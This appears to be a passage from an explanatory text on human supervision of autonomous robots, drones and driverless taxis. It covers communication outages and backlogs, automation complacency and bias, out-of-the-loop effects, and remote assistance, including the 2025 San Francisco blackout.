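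At 10:10 the link recovers and the stored reports arrive together, though not necessarily in order. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes how a University of Colorado team handled delayed data from underground robots. Some of the robots dropped radio beacons that stored data and relayed it to any robot in range. Each robot sent only the changes to its map, because resending the whole map every ten seconds would have used about 360 megabytes in a one-hour mission. The software re-requested missing pieces, accepted them in any order, and used sequence numbers to keep the newest version.

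Software can reassemble a map this way, but the supervisor has to put the events in order herself. A message that the fourth robot is stuck may reach her after the robot has freed itself. If only some of the robots are back in contact, her map mixes positions of different ages, and two robots that appear side by side may never have been near each other. While new requests keep arriving, she has to find out where each robot is now, what it decided while out of contact, and which requests still matter.

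### Ten minutes lost, thirty to catch up

Each of the six robots sends one item every two minutes, such as a photo to check or a route to approve, so three items arrive per minute. Each item takes the supervisor 15 seconds, so in normal operation she is busy for 45 seconds of every minute, a utilization of 75%, and has 15 seconds to spare.

During the ten-minute outage, the robots store 30 items, which amount to 450 seconds of work. After contact returns, new items still take up 45 seconds of every minute, which leaves the operator 15 seconds for the backlog. Clearing it therefore takes 450 / 15 = 30 minutes, and she has no pause until 10:40.

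In general,

time to clear the backlog = length of outage × utilization / (1 − utilization)

The last factor also makes queues grow so steeply in the fan-out calculations. She would catch up in ten minutes at a utilization of 50%, but would need an hour and a half at 90%.

If she takes the oldest items first, a robot that sends a request just after contact returns waits seven and a half minutes for her to start on it. If she takes the newest first, current requests get prompt answers, but the oldest stored item is 40 minutes old when she reaches it. She could sort the items by urgency, but she would have to look at them first. If she spends the first three minutes working out where the robots are, nine more items arrive and she finishes at 10:52 instead of 10:40. If half of the stored items are obsolete and she can dismiss each in three seconds, she catches up in 18 minutes.

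She can also catch up by working faster. At ten seconds per item instead of 15, the backlog shrinks to 300 seconds and her spare time doubles to 30 seconds a minute, so she finishes in ten minutes rather than 30. That makes skimming very tempting. The experiments on time pressure suggest that she would save those five seconds partly by checking less, when her understanding of the robots' situation is at its worst.

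A second outage may begin before she has cleared the backlog from the first. If the link fails for ten minutes in every 40, she finishes it just as the next outage starts. If the link fails more often than that, the backlog grows for the whole shift. She can keep up only if the share of time the link works exceeds her utilization, which here is 75%. In war, an adversary who jams the link can choose when it fails.

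The calculation assumes that the robots keep working without answers. If each robot stopped after its first unanswered request, the supervisor would find only six requests at 10:10 and could clear them in 90 seconds, but the robots would have stood idle for about nine of the ten minutes.

### A simulated drone team on poor networks

Testing every combination of delay and missing links with people would take thousands of trials, so Southern (2010) used a computer model of a person instead in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, a master's thesis at MIT. Southern fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which 30 people supervised the same simulated drones over perfect links. The model took an average of 6.8 seconds to identify a target, 4.0 seconds to confirm a weapon launch and 5.2 seconds to review a plan. It changed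 the proposed plan in 32% of reviews, the same rate as cooperative participants.

Southern simulated ten-minute missions in which four drones had to search for ten moving targets, keep track of the unknown and hostile ones, and destroy the hostile ones. The simulation compared three networks. In the first, every drone could communicate directly with the others and with the ground station. In the second, the drones formed two pairs that could reach each other only through the ground station. In the third, messages could travel only one way around a ring. Each link had a delay of 0 to 10 seconds, so a message passing through the whole ring could take 40 seconds to arrive. Southern ran the simulation 3,780 times.

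| What the team had to do | Effect of longer delays | Effect of the ring network |
|---|---|---|
| Search the area | Slightly worse with any delay, by 2 to 4 percentage points, then level | None detected |
| Find targets | The same | None detected |
| Keep track of targets | Steadily worse | A 10-second delay cost about 15 points, compared with about 4 in the other networks |
| Destroy hostile targets | Steadily worse, by 17 points at 10 seconds | 20% destroyed, compared with 27% and 28% |

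Search remained effective because drones with no other task searched on their own. Destroying a target required a series of messages. A report of the target had to reach the ground station, the operator had to identify the target and approve a plan, the plan had to reach the drones, and the drones had to agree on which of them would attack. A second drone had to keep the target in view, and if the drones lost it before the attack, the task lapsed. Each step added delay, much as each stop does when people steer by move-and-wait.

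The network with two pairs lacked eight of the full network's 20 one-way links but performed about as well. This may be because all its drones had a direct link to the ground station. Southern did not test this by removing particular links, so it isn't clear which links matter most.

Southern found no evidence that reviewing the plan more often made up for poor communications. The system prompted the modelled person to review the plan at intervals ranging from 30 to 120 seconds. Compared with the 120-second interval, reviews every 30 seconds improved tracking by about three points, but the team searched about six points less of the area. Earlier work cited in the thesis gives one reason why frequent reviews might not compensate for a poor link. When information is noisy and several plans are almost equally good, frequent replanning can make the team switch back and forth between them, which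 engineers call churning.

The model is the main weakness of this evidence. It matched the earlier participants on perfect links, but Southern assumed that people would behave the same way on bad ones and recommended experiments to check. A real person might take longer over a target whose position is 40 seconds old, or stop trusting the map. The model also never misidentified a target and always confirmed a launch, so the results measure how much the team got done, not how well the person made decisions. The links were slow or missing but stayed the same throughout each mission, so no one had to catch up after an outage.

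### One supervisor underground

Real supervisors faced intermittent links in the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year robotics competition run by DARPA that ended in September 2021. In the final, robots had 60 minutes to explore an unknown course of tunnels, caves and underground rooms and find 40 objects, including backpacks, ropes and mannequins representing survivors (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). Only one person per team could direct the robots. A team earned a point for naming an object correctly and placing it within five metres of its true position. A limit on the number of reports discouraged guessing.

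The Colorado team, MARBLE, designed its robots to explore without a communications link and to use one when it was available. According to Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, the supervisor intervened only five times in the final, and the team came third. The supervisor could send a robot to a chosen point or drive it by hand. An unreliable link favours sending a destination, because that command has to get through only once, whereas driving needs a continuous link.

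The third-place result shows that a team can do well with very little intervention, but it can't show how much the supervisor added, because the teams used different robots, sensors and software. CSIRO Data61, an Australian team that tied for the top score in the final and came second on a tie-break, tested the supervisor's contribution directly.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 missions with the team's robots. Four were earlier hour-long cave runs, in which robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects. An operator found two of the 16 by inspecting the map. The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison on an outdoor course with barriers, ramps and dead ends. Two expert operators each completed three pairs of half-hour runs, with 16 objects per run. The operator could direct the robots in the first run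 of each pair, and the robots chose for themselves where to go in the second.

The published totals are 90 of 96 objects found with direction and 81 without, but the lists of individual finds give 79 without direction. The difference appears to be two objects that an operator confirmed after time ran out.

| Course and operator | Found with direction | Found without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
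| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

One pair of runs accounts for seven of the 11 objects separating the totals in the table. In that pair, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the undirected robots got stuck in front of it. They also lost one robot to a safety stop after it pulled on a fence. In the directed run, the operator got the robots past the same gap. Without this pair, the totals are 76 and 72 of 80. The operators therefore helped little on most runs but a great deal on one, as one would expect if their main value is in rescuing robots from situations the software can't handle.

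The operators drove a robot by hand for an average of about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the mission time they used what the team calls directed autonomy, in which they assigned tasks or marked areas as important and the robots handled the rest. They sent robots towards promising areas and helped them through rough or narrow places. Directed teams covered about 11% more ground and needed two safety stops rather than three, though so few stops are weak evidence about safety.

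Directing the robots also took up attention. Operators rated their mental demand, time pressure and effort higher than when they only watched. After a robot detected an object, operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at the report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the other runs. In the first directed run, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, and the operator first looked at the report more than ten minutes later. Speed of review was not a goal of the experiment, so an operator in a real rescue might have looked sooner. But this backlog built up even though the links were working and there were only three robots.

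The team had to accept many false alarms from its detection software to find enough objects in an unfamiliar place. Robinson and colleagues write that passing all of these on would have overwhelmed the operator. For the competition final, the team had the robots track detected objects by position on board, which greatly reduced the number of reports they sent. The robots could also drive back towards the base to upload their own stored data and another robot's.

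An operator confirmed every find even in the runs without direction, so the experiment compared an operator who directed and checked with one who only checked. The organizers had also placed radio relays along the course, so communications were reasonable throughout. On a worse link, the operator might not have been able to help at the narrow gap.

Afterward, both operators were more willing to leave the robots alone. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the software and took control, and the robots rolled over and damaged their hardware.

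### When a swarm does better left alone

Fan-out calculations assume that a machine's performance declines while nobody attends to it. A swarm, in which many simple robots coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, may instead need time to settle after a command, and a new command sent too soon disturbs it again. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. The operator gave the whole swarm a direction, but each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their directions with their neighbours'. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little.

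A rough calculation shows why frequent commands slow the swarm. If the robots' errors in direction have a standard deviation of 60 degrees, the average robot moves in the intended direction at only about 58% of its speed. If groups of six then average their directions and their errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to about 24 degrees and the figure rises to about 91%. Each new command brings back the original errors and returns the figure to 58%, so an operator who constantly corrects the swarm may never see it reach 91%.

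Every participant worked once without delay and once with a ten-second delay in each direction, so they saw a command's effect after 20 seconds. With the delay, they gave fewer commands (17.8 on average instead of 27.8) and the swarm stayed better connected, but they found fewer targets (16.7 instead of 19.9). In a third session with the same delay, the display predicted where the robots would be when a command could take effect. Participants then found 18.9 targets, which did not differ significantly from the result without delay.

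So the delay made people more patient, which kept the swarm together, but this did not make up for their outdated view of it. The experiment supports neglect benevolence only indirectly, because Walker and colleagues did not instruct anyone to wait. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives stronger support by proving mathematically that the effect exists for a class of linear systems. It also provides an algorithm for the best moment to send a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment showing that people can learn near-optimal timing, and that they can do better if the display shows how closely the robots agree.

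Waiting is not always right. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes earlier research in which swarms needed a person's help among many obstacles and narrow passages, but did worse when the person controlled them so much that the automation had no chance to work. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a swarm by commanding a helper robot that herded it like a sheepdog. They performed better and reported less workload when they chose ready-made manoeuvres than when they steered the helper directly, though some still wanted to be able to take over the steering if the swarm split.

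After an outage, a supervisor can't tell from an old picture whether a swarm still needs help. A swarm that had split in two when contact was lost at 10:00 may have rejoined by 10:10, and an order to change direction would scatter it again. The supervisor does better to wait one communication round trip for a fresh report, unless the old picture shows an urgent danger, such as robots heading for an open shaft.

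The six robots in the mine don't have to agree on a direction, so the swarm results don't apply to them directly. But a robot that was stuck at 10:00 may be halfway through freeing itself when the link returns. If the supervisor takes over then, she interrupts a manoeuvre she hasn't seen from the beginning.

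## Over-reliance on automation and lapses of attention

Even when the communications link works, a supervisor may not look at what her robots are doing. Researchers call this complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A supervisor with automation bias looks at what the robots are doing but still accepts the software's output.

In the flooded valley, one drone's battery might drain faster than its software predicts. A complacent supervisor misses this because she doesn't open the battery display. Another drone might propose a detour and report that the road is empty while its video shows a van. A supervisor with automation bias glances at the video and approves the detour.

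Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and also to miss problems when the machine raises no alert. Missing problems in this way looks much like complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that attention plays a central role in both.

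### How often a supervisor should look

Nobody can call a supervisor complacent without some idea of how often she ought to look. A simple model gives a rough answer. She looks at a drone every T minutes, and each look costs her k minutes. Faults occur at random, on average once every M minutes, and she finds each one the next time she looks, so it lasts half an interval on average. Each minute of an unnoticed fault does as much harm as losing c minutes of her time. The total cost is lowest when

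T = √(2 × k × M / c)

The table uses c = 2.

| Case | Cost of a look | Time between faults | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 seconds | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| More reliable drone | 15 seconds | 400 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Busy supervisor | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |

A supervisor who looks every ten minutes is complacent in the ordinary case but not in the other two. When she is busy, a look still takes 15 seconds, but it delays urgent work elsewhere. Some of the drop in checking under a heavy workload is therefore sensible, although faults will still go unnoticed for twice as long. An experimenter who only counts missed faults can't tell whether people were careless or had better uses for their time.

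### Why steady machines get less checking

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people perform three tasks in a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. Each person completed four half-hour sessions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

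After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. They could clearly recognize a failure, so they probably missed failures because tracking and fuel management drew their attention away.

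High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. Variation probably helped because people settle into a habit when reliability stays constant, and each change gave them a new reason to question that habit. Farrell and Lewandowsky proposed a related explanation in 2000, based on a computer model in which people gradually learn not to respond to a task while automation handles it.

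A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera similarly found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Designers can hardly solve this by occasionally making a good machine less accurate, since the extra failures would do harm. The 1993 experiment gave each person only two hours with the automation, so it shows that complacency can set in quickly, but not how people monitor a machine that has worked well for months.

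### How people learn what to expect

A supervisor needs a good estimate of a machine's reliability to judge how often to check it. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed how 240 students formed such estimates. The students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55%.

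On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. They also swung strongly with the most recent outcome. Of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared, the best overall assumes that a person keeps two running estimates and updates both after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. One estimate changes slowly and the other quickly. The person relies on the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, since a gap that large suggests something has changed. In the next table, both estimates start at 0.90, and the learning rates (0.03 and 0.35) and threshold (0.31) are average values from one of the experiments.

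| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

In this example, two errors in a row destroy the person's trust, and a single correct answer restores most of it. Neither reaction is reasonable when the machine is right nine times out of ten. Real people varied a lot, however. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, were best described by a model with no learning.

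If reliability drops from 90% to 50%, the slow estimate takes about 23 outcomes to move halfway to the new value. A supervisor who learns the outcome of only one decision in ten would need about 230 decisions.

The students had ideal conditions: they had only one task and saw the correct answer after every ship. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people under a heavier workload may fall back on old judgments and in effect stop learning. An error that nobody notices also looks like a success. If a machine is right 90% of the time and its supervisor notices only a quarter of its errors, it appears to be right 97.5% of the time. In the checking model, she then doubles the interval between looks because faults seem a quarter as common as they are. As a result, she finds faults later, may miss more of them, and trusts the machine even more.

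### Accepting wrong advice

Wrong advice from an automated aid can be worse than no advice. In a 2015 experiment reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to an aid that always worked. Then, without warning, it gave either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When advice is missing, people can at least see that they have to work out the answer themselves.

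The harm from automation errors can also depend on whether the automation only organizes relevant information or recommends a decision. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this in 2007 with 18 people who decided which unit should attack which target in a simulated military command task. Reliable automation made people faster. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it organized information. When it was less reliable, errors reduced accuracy in both cases. In the flooded valley, this suggests that software that proposes a detour is riskier when wrong than software that only marks the power line and the road.

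In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI are better at resisting bad advice. Their 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. Those with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject AI advice. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Evidence about real experts is limited, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

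Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either well tested or still in testing.

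The summary tables show that cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23%. The text of the paper gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but by either set of figures the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. By the rates in the text, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made no significant difference to them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this.

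Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are close to guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, in 2025 rather than 2022, when AI tools were more familiar.

The cadets' preference for well-tested advisers would be sensible in real life, but it couldn't help them here because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described. The study is therefore weak evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. It also didn't randomly assign people to military training, and the cadets had no other tasks competing for their attention.

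People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

### When following the machine makes sense

If a machine is more accurate than its supervisor, relying on it can be rational. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people would have done better if they had adopted the system's answer every time.

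If a machine gets a yes-or-no decision right 95% of the time, its supervisor, working alone, gets it right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 23% of cases. In 19% of all cases only the machine is right, and in 4% only the supervisor is, so the machine is right in about 83% of their disagreements. A supervisor who knows nothing else about the case will therefore be right more often if she defers to the machine.

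But if she has just heard on the radio that a rescue truck is coming down the road, the machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to this detour. One mistake may also do far more harm than the other. With these numbers, she should stop the machine whenever a wrong action would do more than 4.75 times as much harm as a needless stop (0.19 / 0.04), even though the machine is probably right. Needlessly stopping a drone that can hover loses a minute, while letting a weapon fire at the wrong aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, may kill the aircraft's crew.

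Deferring to the machine also defeats the purpose of having her check it. If she judges every case herself, she and the machine make the same mistake in only 1% of cases (0.05 × 0.20). The machine's other errors show up as disagreements, which someone with more time can examine. The table assumes that this person always finds the right answer.

| Cases the supervisor accepts unexamined | Disagreements to review | Machine errors that get through |
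|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 1% |
| Half | 11.5% | 3% |
| All | 0% | 5% |

A supervisor who accepts everything gets 95% of decisions right, the same as the machine alone. That may be a reasonable use of her time if the machine is well tested in the same conditions and nobody counts on her as a safeguard. If her employer treats her approval as a second opinion, it is relying on a check she isn't providing. Even a careful supervisor catches fewer errors than the table suggests when her errors and the machine's are not independent, for instance because the same blurred picture misleads both.

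### What happens when the automation stops

When the automation breaks down, the supervisor must take over the work herself, without its advice. People who have been watching a machine rather than taking part in the decisions often lack the up-to-date knowledge they need to do this, a problem researchers call being out of the loop.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or covered later stages, which run from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. The results are rank correlations, where +1 means that scores always rose with more automation, −1 means that they always fell, and 0 means no consistent trend.

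| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from it | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help in routine operation and to hurt when the automation failed. The trend for workload was weak, with six experiments showing a decrease, two an increase and four no effect.

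The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also chose an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. This fits Rovira and colleagues' finding on wrong advice, and it makes sense if having to choose an action themselves forces people to keep up with the situation. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the experiments, because the results table has no figure for taking over in the other four.

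The meta-analysis also recorded only the direction of each difference and whether it was statistically significant. It therefore shows that people tend to do worse after taking over from a more automated system, but not how much worse. Most of the participants were students.

A designer choosing a degree of automation needs to know how much it helps in routine cases and how much it hurts when it fails. In a hypothetical example, more automation raises the success rate from 95% to 98% in routine cases but lowers it from 80% to 40% when the automation fails. It then yields more successes overall as long as failures make up less than about 7% of cases. It may still be the worse choice, because mistakes may do the most harm in the cases where the automation fails.

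### Long quiet watches

When the automation works well, the supervisor may have almost nothing to do. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) studied how people cope with four hours of this. Participants sat three to a room, each supervising a separate team of four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Participants were allowed to read, eat, talk, or use their phones and the internet. Of the 39 participants, 30 provided complete data.

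The mission required operators to work for an average of 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes. They worked for 11.4% of it, or 27 minutes, because they created extra searches and revised plans unnecessarily, apparently to relieve boredom. Hart had the software prompt different groups to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, but their total working time hardly differed.

Video recordings showed that people focused entirely on the screen 34% of the time. For another 22%, they watched it while doing something else, such as eating or talking. They were distracted for the remaining 44%, or about an hour and three quarters of the four hours. Full attention also declined over that period.

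Performance did not necessarily suffer. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier, busier experiment on the same simulation. Those who paid fuller attention to the screen tended to score higher on finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who worked more found targets sooner, but the automation tracked the targets less well. Some of the best performers stayed intensely focused, while others switched between the mission and other activities to stay engaged.

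Participants knew they were on camera, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. These incentives may have made them more attentive than a supervisor who has worked many quiet shifts without them.

Other studies that Hart reviews found clearer harm. In two experiments on air traffic control, people became slower to detect conflicts between aircraft and missed more of them over two hours. In a study of Predator crews, 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom, and even four-hour shifts left them tired and bored. Another study found that a high percentage of controllers' errors of planning or attention occurred when traffic was simple. This finding is hard to interpret without knowing how much of their working time involved simple traffic.

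Research on partly automated cars, whose drivers must keep watching the road, is also divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found a poorly suited level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

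### A sudden demand after a long calm

Hart's results help explain why a quiet watch can seem harmless. New targets appeared once an hour and the vehicles were slow, so a person who looked away for several minutes usually lost little. Looking away becomes dangerous when several urgent problems arise at once after a long calm.

For example, all four drones over the flooded valley might lose satellite navigation at the same moment and need new instructions within 150 seconds. The table compares a supervisor who has been moderately busy with one who has had nothing to do for three hours. The times are illustrative.

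| Step | After steady work | After a long calm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alerts | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Work out where the drones are and what they are doing | Already known | 60 seconds |
| Instruct each drone | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Last drone has its instructions | After 125 seconds | After 240 seconds |
| Drones instructed in time | 4 | 1 |

The supervisor who has been working handles the surge in time. The other supervisor is slower after her quiet shift. This would not have mattered if the shift had stayed quiet, but during the surge she has no time to spare, and three drones are left without instructions. Her delays add up because the fourth drone has to wait through the delays of the other three.

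A person who has had little to do may be out of practice, as Bainbridge argued, and may not realize how much she has missed. If the software offers a single recovery plan for all four drones, she has good reason to accept it, because to check it she would need to know the drones' positions and condition, and she hasn't had time to catch up on them.

A broken link can cause the same sequence even when the supervisor is conscientious. The supervisor at the mine could have watched the frozen map for the whole outage and still been unprepared for the backlog.

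## Remote assistance for driverless taxis

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Remote staff at driverless taxi companies work this way, waiting for a car to request help instead of watching it drive. This mostly spares them long, quiet hours of monitoring, but whoever answers a request knows nothing about the scene beforehand and has to build situation awareness within seconds.

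### How a car asks a question

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora, a driverless truck company, replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its remote staff provide only information or advice, which the truck follows only if it finds a safe way to do so.

The taxi companies described similar arrangements. When a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. According to Motional's letter, agents can view data from the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin. Agents at Zoox, which Amazon owns, also see the car's planned actions.

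Waymo sends each request to a free agent certified for that kind of question. Some agents check whether a cabin is clean, and others suggest paths around obstacles. An agent usually answers within seconds and then returns to a common pool. Waymo's letter says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers. The company measures agents' performance by correctness and handling time. Scoring them on speed could create the kind of time pressure that made people in experiments check less.

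The car normally makes the final decision about how to move. It can reject a remote agent's advice or delay acting on it, as one Waymo did when it detected a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. Tesla also lets staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. But if a car waits for an answer before continuing, the agent in effect decides whether it moves, as in management by consent.

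### Staffing and latency

In February 2026, about 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That would be 64 cars per agent if Waymo had added no staff.

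The ratio is a poor measure of workload without the rate of requests. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, agents would stay below 70% utilization only if each car sent no more than about one request every half hour. All seven companies refused to disclose their rates, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Markey's office. Waymo says its rate per mile has fallen but treats the figure as a trade secret.

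The companies disclosed more about latency. The table gives one-way figures from the report, with a dash where it has none.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms (median) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
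| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office considers this spread a safety risk and notes that no federal standard limits latency for remote assistance, but the research it cites on the danger of 300 ms of latency is about remote driving. When a stopped Waymo gets its answer from the Philippines instead of Michigan, the round trip takes about 0.2 seconds longer, which matters little unless the scene is changing quickly.

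Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. The timeline combines the company's account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

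| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
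| After 5:14 p.m. | A stalled Waymo blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, mention 1,500 stalled taxis, but that is roughly the number of stops, not cars.

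The delays also created work for people outside the company. City dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more emergency calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours in total on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

### Too many requests or too little signal?

Within days of the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It said that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog, and that the resulting delays had added to congestion. Its later answer to the regulator gives the same explanation and doesn't mention any loss of network connection.

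Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and that outside experts suspected the cars had lost contact with the agents. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* offers three explanations, labeled as speculation: the wireless links failed, the cars rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", with too many cars needing help at once.

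A complete loss of contact doesn't fit the evidence well. Waymo says cars that lose contact can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, yet many stood in intersections, so either they were waiting for an answer or this safeguard failed. Connections may still have been weak, which would have made a backlog worse by lengthening each exchange.

The number of dark signals can't explain the backlog by itself. If the cars crossed 7,000 of them between noon and 5:55 p.m., they crossed about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had taken an agent 30 seconds, the work would have occupied only about ten agents full time. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 on duty across all its cities. The requests must therefore have been heavily concentrated, unusually slow to answer, limited to a few certified agents, or badly queued, or many of them were about something other than the crossings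 Waymo counted. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

### Why a shared cause defeats the staffing plan

A shared pool of agents works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose a fleet sends an average of 25 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of √25 = 5. A company that can answer 40 requests a minute will receive more than 40 in only about one minute out of 500.

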